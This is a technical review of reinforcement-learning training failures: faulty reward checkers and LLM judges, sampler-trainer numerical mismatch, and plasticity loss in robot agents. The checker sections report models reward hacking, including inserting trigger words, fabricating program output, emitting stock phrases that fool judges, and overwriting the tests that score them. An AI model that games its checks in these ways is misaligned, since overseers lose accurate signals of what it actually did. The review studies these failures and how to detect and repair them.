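Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on arithmetic problems, where they always knew the correct answer. The model had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built specific errors into an otherwise perfect checker and used it to train two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a close variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems, with four answers per problem. They then tested the trained models on 500 new problems.

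| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B, right at first attempt | OLMo3-7B, right at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
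| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up performing almost as well as it would have with a perfect checker. They put random errors and systematic false negatives in this class. That is generous in one case, where the checker rejected half of the model's correct answers and OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

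In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off too early. With the checker that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate climbed to almost 100% by about step 50. After that, nearly every answer earned the full reward, so there was little left to learn from. The keyword "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model opened its answers with the word and then did the sum mostly correctly, but the reward no longer favored better arithmetic. Some of the apparent progress in these runs may not be better arithmetic, since the untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3% when its answers are sampled less randomly.

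In a collapse, the model loses ability it had before training. A model rewarded for "python" replaced its usual working with a program for the sum, which it could not run, and then made up the program's output. The checker rewarded these answers whatever number they contained, so the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

The three outcomes held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides some evidence beyond arithmetic. It compares exact rewards, compiled from executable rules, with versions that corrupt one stage of the check. One version that accepted too much lowered true reward in every replication run, though the drop was not always statistically significant.

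### Why a low starting error rate does not predict safety

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" lies in what else the model does when it writes the word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage is the advantage a perfect checker would have given. Suppose 20% of the answers to a question are right, so the standard deviation of the true rewards is 0.4. A right answer then has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 40% of the answers containing a certain phrase are right, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.5. If only 10% of the answers containing it are right, its conditional advantage is −0.25. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in right answers, so rewarding it does limited harm.

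To see how well this predicts the outcome, Egashira and colleagues picked about 60 three-token phrases that OLMo3-7B already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained a separate model for each, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
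| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because the model learned them along with correct working. For the phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how common they were. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about half as common as "Reason step by" at the start, and it disappeared during training.

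A plausible reason is that wrong answers that the checker accepts compete with right answers for probability. OLMo3-7B got about 16% of its sums right before training. A phrase that appeared in 12.8% of answers was therefore rewarded almost as often as correct arithmetic, while one that appeared in 5.9% was rewarded about a third as often.

These two quantities don't predict everything. Egashira and colleagues report a complete collapse despite a very low initial false-positive rate, and they switched from single tokens to phrases partly because single tokens followed the trend less consistently. Most phrases had only one training run.

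A stricter checker can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance for near misses by accepting errors on only one side of the right value. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the reward now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Accepting errors on both sides had kept the model's answers centred on the right value.

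The same faulty checker can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that had ruined the other two models made no errors on it and training went normally. A checker that accepted near misses made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested, though it only made the others plateau. The model could already get close to the right value, and getting closer earned it no extra reward.

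The Youden index, J, would not have predicted any of these collapses. The equation for random errors predicts collapse when J is below zero, but these checkers never reject a right answer, so J equals one minus the false-positive rate and cannot be negative. The equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, whereas these checkers reward every wrong answer with the trigger and no others.

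A trigger that works only some of the time is much less harmful. When "python" earned the false reward 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it. Triggers that are hard to produce on purpose also did less damage. A checker that accepted any answer within a set length range mostly delayed learning, except when the range was close to the length the model naturally wrote.

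### Why wrongly rejected answers mostly cause delay

If the checker systematically rejects right answers in one format, training lowers the false-negative rate, because right answers in other formats still earn a reward and so become more common. The model still has to get the sum right to earn a reward, which is not true when the checker accepts wrong answers.

This worked even in an extreme test, where Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. At first, almost no correct answers earned a reward. Qwen3-1.7B then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to write English that the language detector did not recognize, a habit that would make it a poor assistant. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic.

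However, the model can learn to avoid the checker's error only if some answers don't trigger it. If the checker rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, whatever its form, the model learns nothing from those questions, however long it trains.

### Rule checkers and model judges in practice

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors by hand, but checkers in actual use also accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right. But the checkers recognized only 86% of right answers on average, and fewer as the models writing the answers got stronger. On general science questions, they recognized less than 60%. They usually missed a right answer because it was written in an unexpected form, such as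 "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

These rejections modestly lowered the trained model's scores. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker alone, then with a small language model added to recheck the answers the rules rejected. Adding the second check raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took about 26% longer. More training with the rule-based checker alone did not close the gap, so the rejections did more than slow learning.

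They then fine-tuned the small model to make it a better checker. Its precision on a fixed set of answers rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it became a worse source of rewards. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply while those from GPT-4o, the reference judge, did not. Most of the answers that exploited it contained no solution, and accuracy eventually collapsed.

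The original small checker was not exploited this way during training, but it was still vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues tested it with deliberately meaningless or misleading answers, several types fooled it more than 20% of the time. They suspect that the model being trained was too weak to discover these answers. A checker that works when training one model may therefore fail with a stronger one.

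Other judges have failed in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) in which 94% of the model's outputs became a single stock phrase that the judge accepted. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. One reward model in the survey made the opposite error more often, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

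A model can still exploit a checker that uses a fixed rule instead of a language model if the rule checks the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026) covers puzzles in which a model has to work out a general rule from labelled examples. The checker accurately tested whether the answer gave each example its correct label, but it did not test whether the model had found a general rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and from about step 250 the reward kept rising while true performance stalled.

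The danger is greater when the model can alter the checker itself. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), models could overwrite the tests that scored their programs. Two of eight models learned this trick from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the trick, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six learned it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Most models in both groups did not learn the trick to any great extent, so models do not always exploit the errors available to them.

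### Leaky unit tests that did little damage

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that false positives don't always lead to collapse. Zhang compared two sets of unit tests for the same 250 Python problems from MBPP. The original set has about 3 tests per problem and lets some wrong programs through, while the extended set has about 105 per problem. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B five times with each set, for 400 steps per run.

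The model trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward than the model trained on the extended tests. On 292 other problems, scored with extended tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in 800-step runs with two other models either. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching new ones.

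In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, no accepted program passed the extended tests, so training reinforced only apparently incorrect programs in those groups. On the problems with the weakest tests, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

However, the extended tests rejected some good programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that these tests had rejected and confirmed real bugs in 47.6%. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The experiment therefore compares a checker that is too lenient with one that is partly too strict. The models also improved by only two or three points in total on the other problems, which left little room for a large difference to appear. A harmful effect is still possible in larger models or longer runs.

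### One trick for every question or a different one for each

A model that learns a single rewarded keyword can use it on every arithmetic problem, whereas a buggy program that passes the tests for one problem works only on that problem. Li and colleagues propose that this difference explains much of the disagreement between studies such as Zhang's and Egashira and colleagues'.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong number. They kept this false-positive rate fixed and varied only how many problems shared the same wrong number. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong number, training cut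 this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong number, training raised the share to 16.0%, and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. If the checker accepts a wrong number on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, that one problem pushes the model slightly toward the number and the others push it away. If the checker accepts the number on every problem, they all push the model toward it. Under simplifying assumptions, an accepted error grows while the share of problems on which the checker accepts it exceeds the model's average reward, and shrinks after that. An error accepted on 30% of problems could spread early in training and fade once the model earns a reward more than 30% of the time. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, it no longer mattered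 whether the problems shared the same wrong number.

This fits "Certainly", which worked on every sum, and Zhang's buggy programs, which mostly worked on one problem each. It is still a hypothesis for large models, and the toy results depend on the size of the training steps. The increase from 12.8% to 16.0% was within the margin of error and came largely from one run out of ten. With steps three times larger, the wrong number became much more common in all ten runs.

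### Finding and removing errors that earn rewards

Collecting more marks from the same checker cannot reveal its false positives. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where every accepted answer is right with one where some are wrong. The questions, answers, marks and updates are identical in both, so no program that relies on the training record alone can tell them apart. Similarly, no adjustment based only on that record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers. Solving either problem requires outside knowledge of what a right answer is.

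Checking for these errors can be as simple as reading a random sample of the accepted answers. If one in six accepted answers is wrong, a sample of 20 will contain at least one error 97% of the time. If only one in 100 is wrong, the chance is 18%. A small sample will therefore probably miss an exploitable error early in training, when it is still rare, so the checks have to continue as the model changes. Moya and colleagues used labels from such checks to correct the updates directly. In their language-model experiment, accuracy had been falling while the reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall.

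Occasionally using a perfect checker has a similar effect. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step was mostly enough to get training past a plateau, though with a delay. They needed it at every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

A better judge can also help, though accuracy on old answers is a poor guide to choosing one. Huang and colleagues had more success with a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning that a misleading answer could steer. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. *AdvJudge-Zero* instead retrained its judge on the tricks it had found. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented all the collapses that false positives had caused, but a new search found other tricks that worked on the retrained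 judge 9% to 31% of the time.

Leaky tests are easier to repair because they can be found in advance. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted fairly well which problems would have apparent errors rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of those rewards.

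The choice of which errors to repair first matters as much as the number repaired. In the multiplication experiments, Li and colleagues compared repairs that removed equal numbers of false positives from the checker, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in accuracy. They recommend starting with the wrong answers that the model already gives to many different questions.

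## Training on text sampled by a slightly different copy of the model

Training data can be flawed even when the checker is perfect. The update assumes that the answers came from the policy being trained, which is only approximately true in large-scale language-model training. One program generates the answers and another computes the updates, and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even with identical weights. Several groups have seen training collapse alongside this gap, but they disagree about the cause.

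### Two engines with the same weights

Generating the answers takes most of the time in each training step, about 80% by an estimate cited in *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Programs called inference engines, such as vLLM, generate text much faster than training software can. The usual set-up therefore copies the model's weights into an inference engine, called the sampler, which generates the answers one token at a time. A separate program, the trainer, then processes all the tokens of each finished answer in parallel and computes the update.

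The sampler and trainer compute the same function mathematically, but computers round every intermediate result, so the order of additions matters. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format that has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2, so (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. The sampler and trainer often use different kernels (the low-level routines that run on a graphics chip), and even a single kernel may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

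Most of the resulting differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence written by an 8-billion-parameter model, and the sampler and trainer agree closely on most of its tokens. But at one point, the sampler's most likely token is "that", while the trainer gives a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the two programs' probabilities for the same token differed by as much as a factor of about 2.7.

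The gap is larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert, which affects every later layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model with a dense one, which has no router. The dense model's differences were about as large as rounding would produce. The mixture-of-experts model also had some very large differences, which became more common when the engines chose different experts at more layers.

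Sampling settings can also create a gap between the sampler's probabilities and the trainer's. For example, a sampler that runs at a low temperature picks likely tokens more often than the trainer's probabilities imply. The fix given in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) is to divide the trainer's raw scores by the same temperature.

### How a small gap biases the update

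The importance ratio measures the gap for a single token:

importance ratio = trainer's probability of the token / sampler's probability of the token

The data are on-policy if the ratio is 1 everywhere. Otherwise they are off-policy, and the update is biased even when every reward is correct.

Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. At some point in the text, the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.50 each, but the sampler writes A 52% of the time. If softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities, each A raises A's score by 0.5 (times the learning rate) and each B lowers it by 0.5. These changes would cancel on average if the trainer had written the text. Because the sampler wrote it, the average change is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = +0.02 (times the learning rate), so A becomes more likely only because the sampler writes it more often than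 the trainer would.

The importance ratios are 0.50 / 0.52 = 0.962 for A and 0.50 / 0.48 = 1.042 for B. Multiplying each push by its ratio brings the average back to zero.

Marek and Ryabinin call this unwanted push "drift". GRPO reduces drift by subtracting the group's mean reward, but doesn't remove it, because the advantages average to zero over whole answers and not at each point within them. Drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler after a promising start to an answer, when the expected advantage is positive, and pushes it away after a mistake, when the expected advantage is negative. GRPO's probability ratio usually doesn't help, because it compares the trainer with an earlier version of itself, not with the sampler.

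Small differences can add up over a long answer, because the answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, a 2,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.001²⁰⁰⁰, or about 7.4, and an 8,000-token answer has a ratio of nearly 3,000. If the differences are the same size but each is equally likely to go either way, they nearly cancel, and the answer's ratio typically stays within about 4.5% of 1 for 2,000 tokens and about 9% for 8,000.

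Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that the error in the average update grows no faster than the square of the answer's length. One factor of length comes from adding up the errors of individual tokens. The other arises because each token follows text that the trainer might have been less likely to produce. Tripling the length could therefore multiply the error by up to nine.

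### When training collapses, and what warns of it

To test whether the gap alone can ruin training, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* removes it and changes nothing else, using VeXact, a sampler that gives exactly the same probabilities as the trainer. The experiment compared VeXact with vLLM on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It used a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, so the sampler's weights were never out of date.

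With vLLM, the training reward rose to 0.574, then began to fall after step 280 and ended at 0.255. The score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training remained stable, and the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. The mismatch therefore caused the collapse, at least in this set-up.

The same happened with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and runs with other random seeds supported the result. With VeXact, the reward stayed at around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. In that run, the trainer recalculated the old probabilities used in GRPO's ratio. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities instead prevented the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

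Researchers often track the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, as a warning sign. In the run with recalculated probabilities, the KL estimates stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. These estimates were calculated between the trainer and its own earlier version, so they could not reflect the trainer's disagreement with the sampler.

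Comparing the trainer and sampler directly is more useful. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that the gap between them grew before every collapse they saw. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the gap grew at about the same time as accuracy collapsed, around step 300, which leaves little time to act.

The earliest sign of collapse in those runs was that answers got longer. The average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 110, nearly 200 steps before the collapse. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same jump around step 90. The signal makes sense because small differences can accumulate further in longer answers. But answers also get longer when a model learns to reason for longer, and a warning rule based on two models from one family could raise false alarms.

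### Limiting the importance weights

Multiplying each token's update by its importance ratio corrects, in principle, for the difference between the two copies of the model, but in practice a few enormous ratios dominate the update. Yu and colleagues measured the ratios in a trained mixture-of-experts model and calculated that weighting by the exact ratios would make their bound on the random error more than 20 times as large as with no correction.

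Practical methods therefore limit the weights, which brings back some of the bias. Truncation caps a large ratio, often at 2, while masking drops the token or the whole answer.

Qi and colleagues tested these methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. They ran the tests in two software frameworks, so the results below are given in pairs.

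| Number format | Correction | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | None (GRPO) | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16 | Truncated weight for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16 | Masked weight for each whole answer | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | Plain importance weights | 99% | Stable |

Whole-answer weights correct more of the bias, but each is a product of thousands of ratios, so they vary widely and slow learning. Calculating the ratios for these GRPO corrections also requires an extra pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes about 25% of the training computation. If generating the answers takes 80% of each step and training takes the other 20%, the extra pass takes about 5% of the step.

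Truncation works better in some other set-ups. Qiu and colleagues ran the sampler in FP8, an 8-bit format, which sped up generation by 10–20% for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and by 30–50% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Accuracy was similar to that with a 16-bit sampler when they capped the weights at 2, but the dense model's accuracy fell noticeably without the weights. In the VeXact experiments, combining truncated token weights with the rejection of whole answers came close to the zero-mismatch run, but choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork without such a run for comparison.

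Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap on the importance ratio targets the wrong tokens. Suppose the trainer's odds for a token are five times the sampler's. If the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, which exceeds a cap of 2. If the trainer gives it 0.99, the ratio is only 0.99 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04, well under the cap. Their method therefore tightens the cap as the trainer's confidence rises. It had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of the three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

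### Making the engines agree

Changing the number format can reduce the mismatch itself. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, covers a huge range of values but leaves large gaps between them. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Qi and colleagues found that switching both engines to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller, with no loss of speed.

FP16's narrow range can turn small gradients into zeros. Standard software avoids this by scaling the gradients up during the calculation, though Qi and colleagues expect very large models might need extra engineering. Running only the sampler in a 32-bit format also stabilized training, but it made generation nearly three times slower.

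Matched kernels, as in VeXact, can remove the numerical gap completely. They do every addition in the same order regardless of batch size, and both engines have to use the same model code. This takes a lot of engineering work and loses some of the speed that was the reason for using a separate sampler.

Router replay is a narrower fix for mixture-of-experts models. It records the sampler's choice of experts and makes the trainer use the same ones, which removes the routing disagreements but not the ordinary rounding differences. Qiu and colleagues had some success reducing the mismatch with an even simpler step, keeping the router in 16 bits while the rest of the sampler used 8. Moving the router to 32 bits reduced it little further.

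Agreement between the engines also helps when the model is used after training. Importance weights improve the model as the trainer computes it, but users get answers from the inference engine, which computes slightly different probabilities. Qi and colleagues suggest this mismatch is partly why the stable BF16 run in the table scored 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for FP16.

### Rounding, optimization or drift

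In October 2025, Qi and colleagues concluded that BF16's rounding was the root cause of the mismatch between the two copies. Switching to FP16 made training more stable for every algorithm they tried and in several model families.

Zhang and colleagues challenged this in February 2026. Their FP16 runs collapsed much as their BF16 runs did. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the mismatch stayed small for much longer, which a fixed rounding error would not explain. They suspect that training moves the weights into a region where small numerical differences have larger effects, but they haven't shown this directly.

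One proposed remedy is to start with the normal learning rate and halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The interval is about 1.8 times the number of training steps before answer length jumps. For the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, while an interval of 250 only delayed it. The method needs no extra computation, but it slows later learning, and the factor of 1.8 is based on only two models.

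In September 2026, Marek and Ryabinin proposed a third explanation, that even a small, constant gap can do growing damage through drift. In the example with tokens A and B, the sampler wrote A too often and the trainer moved toward A. The sampler then receives the new weights, and its rounding again makes A a little too likely, so the trainer moves further toward A. A model that learns from another model's fixed text doesn't drift this way, because it can stop changing once it matches the text.

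They tested this with score centering, which removes drift without using importance ratios. It calculates the average push (+0.02 in the example) that the sampler's text would cause if every reward were equal, then subtracts it. In practice, it needs the sampler's probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens, and run times stayed within 1% of the usual.

When Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit sampler, even uncorrected training was stable. When they also stored the sampler's working memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% training accuracy and truncated weights reached 51%. With a still cruder sampler, score centering reached 30%, truncated weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%. This is good evidence that drift causes the damage when the mismatch is severe. Marek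 and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe and used short answers, as a stand-in for longer training with a milder mismatch.

Drift could reconcile much of the earlier evidence. More precise numbers make each unwanted push smaller, and a lower learning rate makes the model move less, so both should delay a collapse. Zhang and colleagues' FP16 result fits less well. If FP16 reduced the mismatch as much in their set-up as it did in Qi and colleagues', the collapse should have come much later. Something else may have caused that collapse, with the mismatch only a symptom. A run with zero mismatch in the same set-up would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

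The groups also disagree about whether the numerical gap grows. Qiu and colleagues saw it stay stable in a dense model and grow in a mixture-of-experts model, but Zhang and colleagues saw it grow in dense models too, so model architecture can't fully explain whether it grows.

### When the sampler holds older weights

A sampler can also differ from the trainer because its weights are out of date. This is called policy lag, and it would exist even if both engines did exact arithmetic. Companies accept some lag because one programming task may take minutes and another hours, and hardware would sit idle if the trainer waited for the slowest.

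*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates lag from numerical error by running the trainer once more with the sampler's old weights. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.24 under the sampler, 0.25 under the trainer with the old weights, and 0.30 under the trainer with its current weights. The numerical part of the importance ratio is 0.25 / 0.24 ≈ 1.04, and the lag part is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.20. Their product is the full ratio, 0.30 / 0.24 = 1.25.

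In one experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained for 40 steps on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. Before training, it solved 8.2% of the test puzzles. One sampler used the current weights in 8 bits, and another used 16 bits but kept the initial weights throughout. The gap caused by 8-bit precision stayed at about 2% per token, while the gap caused by outdated weights grew about a hundredfold.

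| Correction | Solved after training, 8-bit sampler | Solved after training, outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

With an up-to-date 16-bit sampler, the model solved 46.5% of the puzzles. The test had only 64 puzzles, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the columns is large. Score centering is enough for a steady numerical gap, but it handles lag poorly because it still measures the link between tokens and rewards on the old policy's text. The resulting errors move the trainer further from the sampler, which increases the lag at the next step. Importance weights partly counter this effect.

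The two causes also explain a puzzling result with PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its limit on probability changes. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO still worked with an outdated sampler but collapsed with a low-precision one. In Li, Zhou and Lan's experiment, PPO failed with the outdated sampler too, solving none of the test puzzles. They attribute this to the limit in their version of PPO, which compared the current trainer with the trainer at the start of each batch and so left out the lag that had built up since the sampler's last update. Comparing the current trainer with the sampler's weights would have included that lag.

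Importance weights stop working when the sampler lags too far behind the trainer, because a few tokens then dominate. Researchers track this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tokens that would be as informative as the weighted ones. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below half the actual number of tokens at step 11, just as the model began to diverge from models trained with an up-to-date sampler. By step 30, the difference was 152 times as large as the difference between two ordinary runs. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore copy the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half the number of tokens. This prevented collapses that limiting the importance weights had not. The fixed schedule in their experiment would not have updated the sampler until step 64.

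## Simulated robots with changing data and noisy sensors

Agents that learn to walk often reuse old data because new experience is hard to collect, so much of their training data comes from policies far worse than the current one. They also learn from value estimates that keep changing. Experiments on simulated robots show that a network can lose its ability to learn under these conditions, even when the environment stays the same and every sensor reading is exact. Noisy sensors can make the problem worse.

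### Two shifts inside value learning

Many algorithms train a network, called the critic, to predict the return that follows an action. For each record in the replay buffer, the critic has to fit

target = reward + γ × critic's own estimate for the best action in the next state

The mix of states in the records changes because the policy improves. A robot that keeps falling over fills its buffer with records of lying on the ground, and once it can stand, it meets states it has hardly any data about. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, write the buffer after each new episode as a weighted average:

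new buffer = k/(k + 1) × old buffer + 1/(k + 1) × latest episode

Here k is the number of earlier episodes. The thousandth episode makes up only 0.1% of the data, although it reflects the current policy better than any other episode in the buffer.

Older records are also used in more updates. If an agent makes one update per step and samples evenly from a buffer that never discards anything, the number of times it draws a record from step t of a T-step run is roughly proportional to ln(T/t). In a run of a million steps, a record from step 1,000 gets about ten times as many draws as one from step 500,000.

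The targets change because they depend on the critic's own estimates, which change during training. If a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright and γ is 0.99, the true value of standing is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A critic whose estimates start at zero gets a target of 1 in the first round of fitting, 1.99 in the second and about 63 in the hundredth, even though the records stay the same.

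Wu and colleagues combine both shifts in one calculation. They assume that the critic fits the old buffer as well as it can before the next episode arrives, so the gradients from the old records cancel out. The next update then starts with only two contributions, one from the new episode and one from the change in the targets. With k episodes in the buffer, the new episode's contribution has a weight of 1/k, so the network responds less to new experience as the buffer grows.

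This result is clearest for the last step of an episode, which has no next state, so its target doesn't change. At earlier steps, the changing targets may keep the updates large. Practical algorithms also don't fully fit the buffer between episodes.

### Plasticity loss and its possible causes

Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to fit new data. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at something it had already learned, but the two can occur together.

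Bordne and Biedenkapp measure plasticity with a small test task. They take the critic's current outputs for a set of inputs, shift each output by a random amount between −1 and 1, and train the network towards the shifted outputs for a fixed number of steps. Then

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

The shifts are sines of random angles, so the mean squared error starts at about 0.5 whatever the network has learned. If training reduces the error to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. A network that can no longer change has a plasticity of 0. The test measures whether a network can fit arbitrary changes, which is not quite the same as whether it can learn to walk better.

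Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found three changes inside networks that were losing plasticity. First, some units became inactive. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and if that happens for every example, the unit passes back no gradient and its incoming weights stop changing. Second, the rank of the features fell, which means that many units in a layer had become redundant and fewer could have produced the same output. Third, the weights grew larger.

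Learning slows as weights grow because an update of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) describes this with an effective learning rate. For Adam, the most common optimizer in reinforcement learning, this is the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights, so tripling the weights cuts it to a third. The formula is exact only for networks whose output stays the same when all their weights are scaled by the same factor.

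These three changes don't fully explain plasticity loss. When Dohare and colleagues trained networks on images of digits using dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, plasticity loss got worse while all three measures stayed about the same. Two other explanations, overfitting to early data and runaway value estimates, come from work on reinforcement learning itself.

### Early data and periodic resets

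*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) tested how much harm early data can do. A simulated four-legged robot was trained to run with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm in which one network chooses actions and others estimate their value. One agent trained normally. Another made 100,000 updates on its first 100 records and then trained normally. The second agent still had not recovered after collecting almost a million more records.

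A milder version of this problem occurs in practice because researchers often make several updates per step to get more out of scarce data. With nine updates per step, SAC did poorly at learning to run. Nikishin and colleagues then gave the failing agent's buffer to an agent with new random weights, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The problem was therefore in the old network, since the data was good enough to learn from.

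Their remedy is to reset the network to new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. In the SAC experiments, they reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. Performance collapsed after each reset, but in some tasks it returned to its earlier level within a few thousand steps, and in others it went on to exceed that level. Emptying the buffer as well greatly hurt performance.

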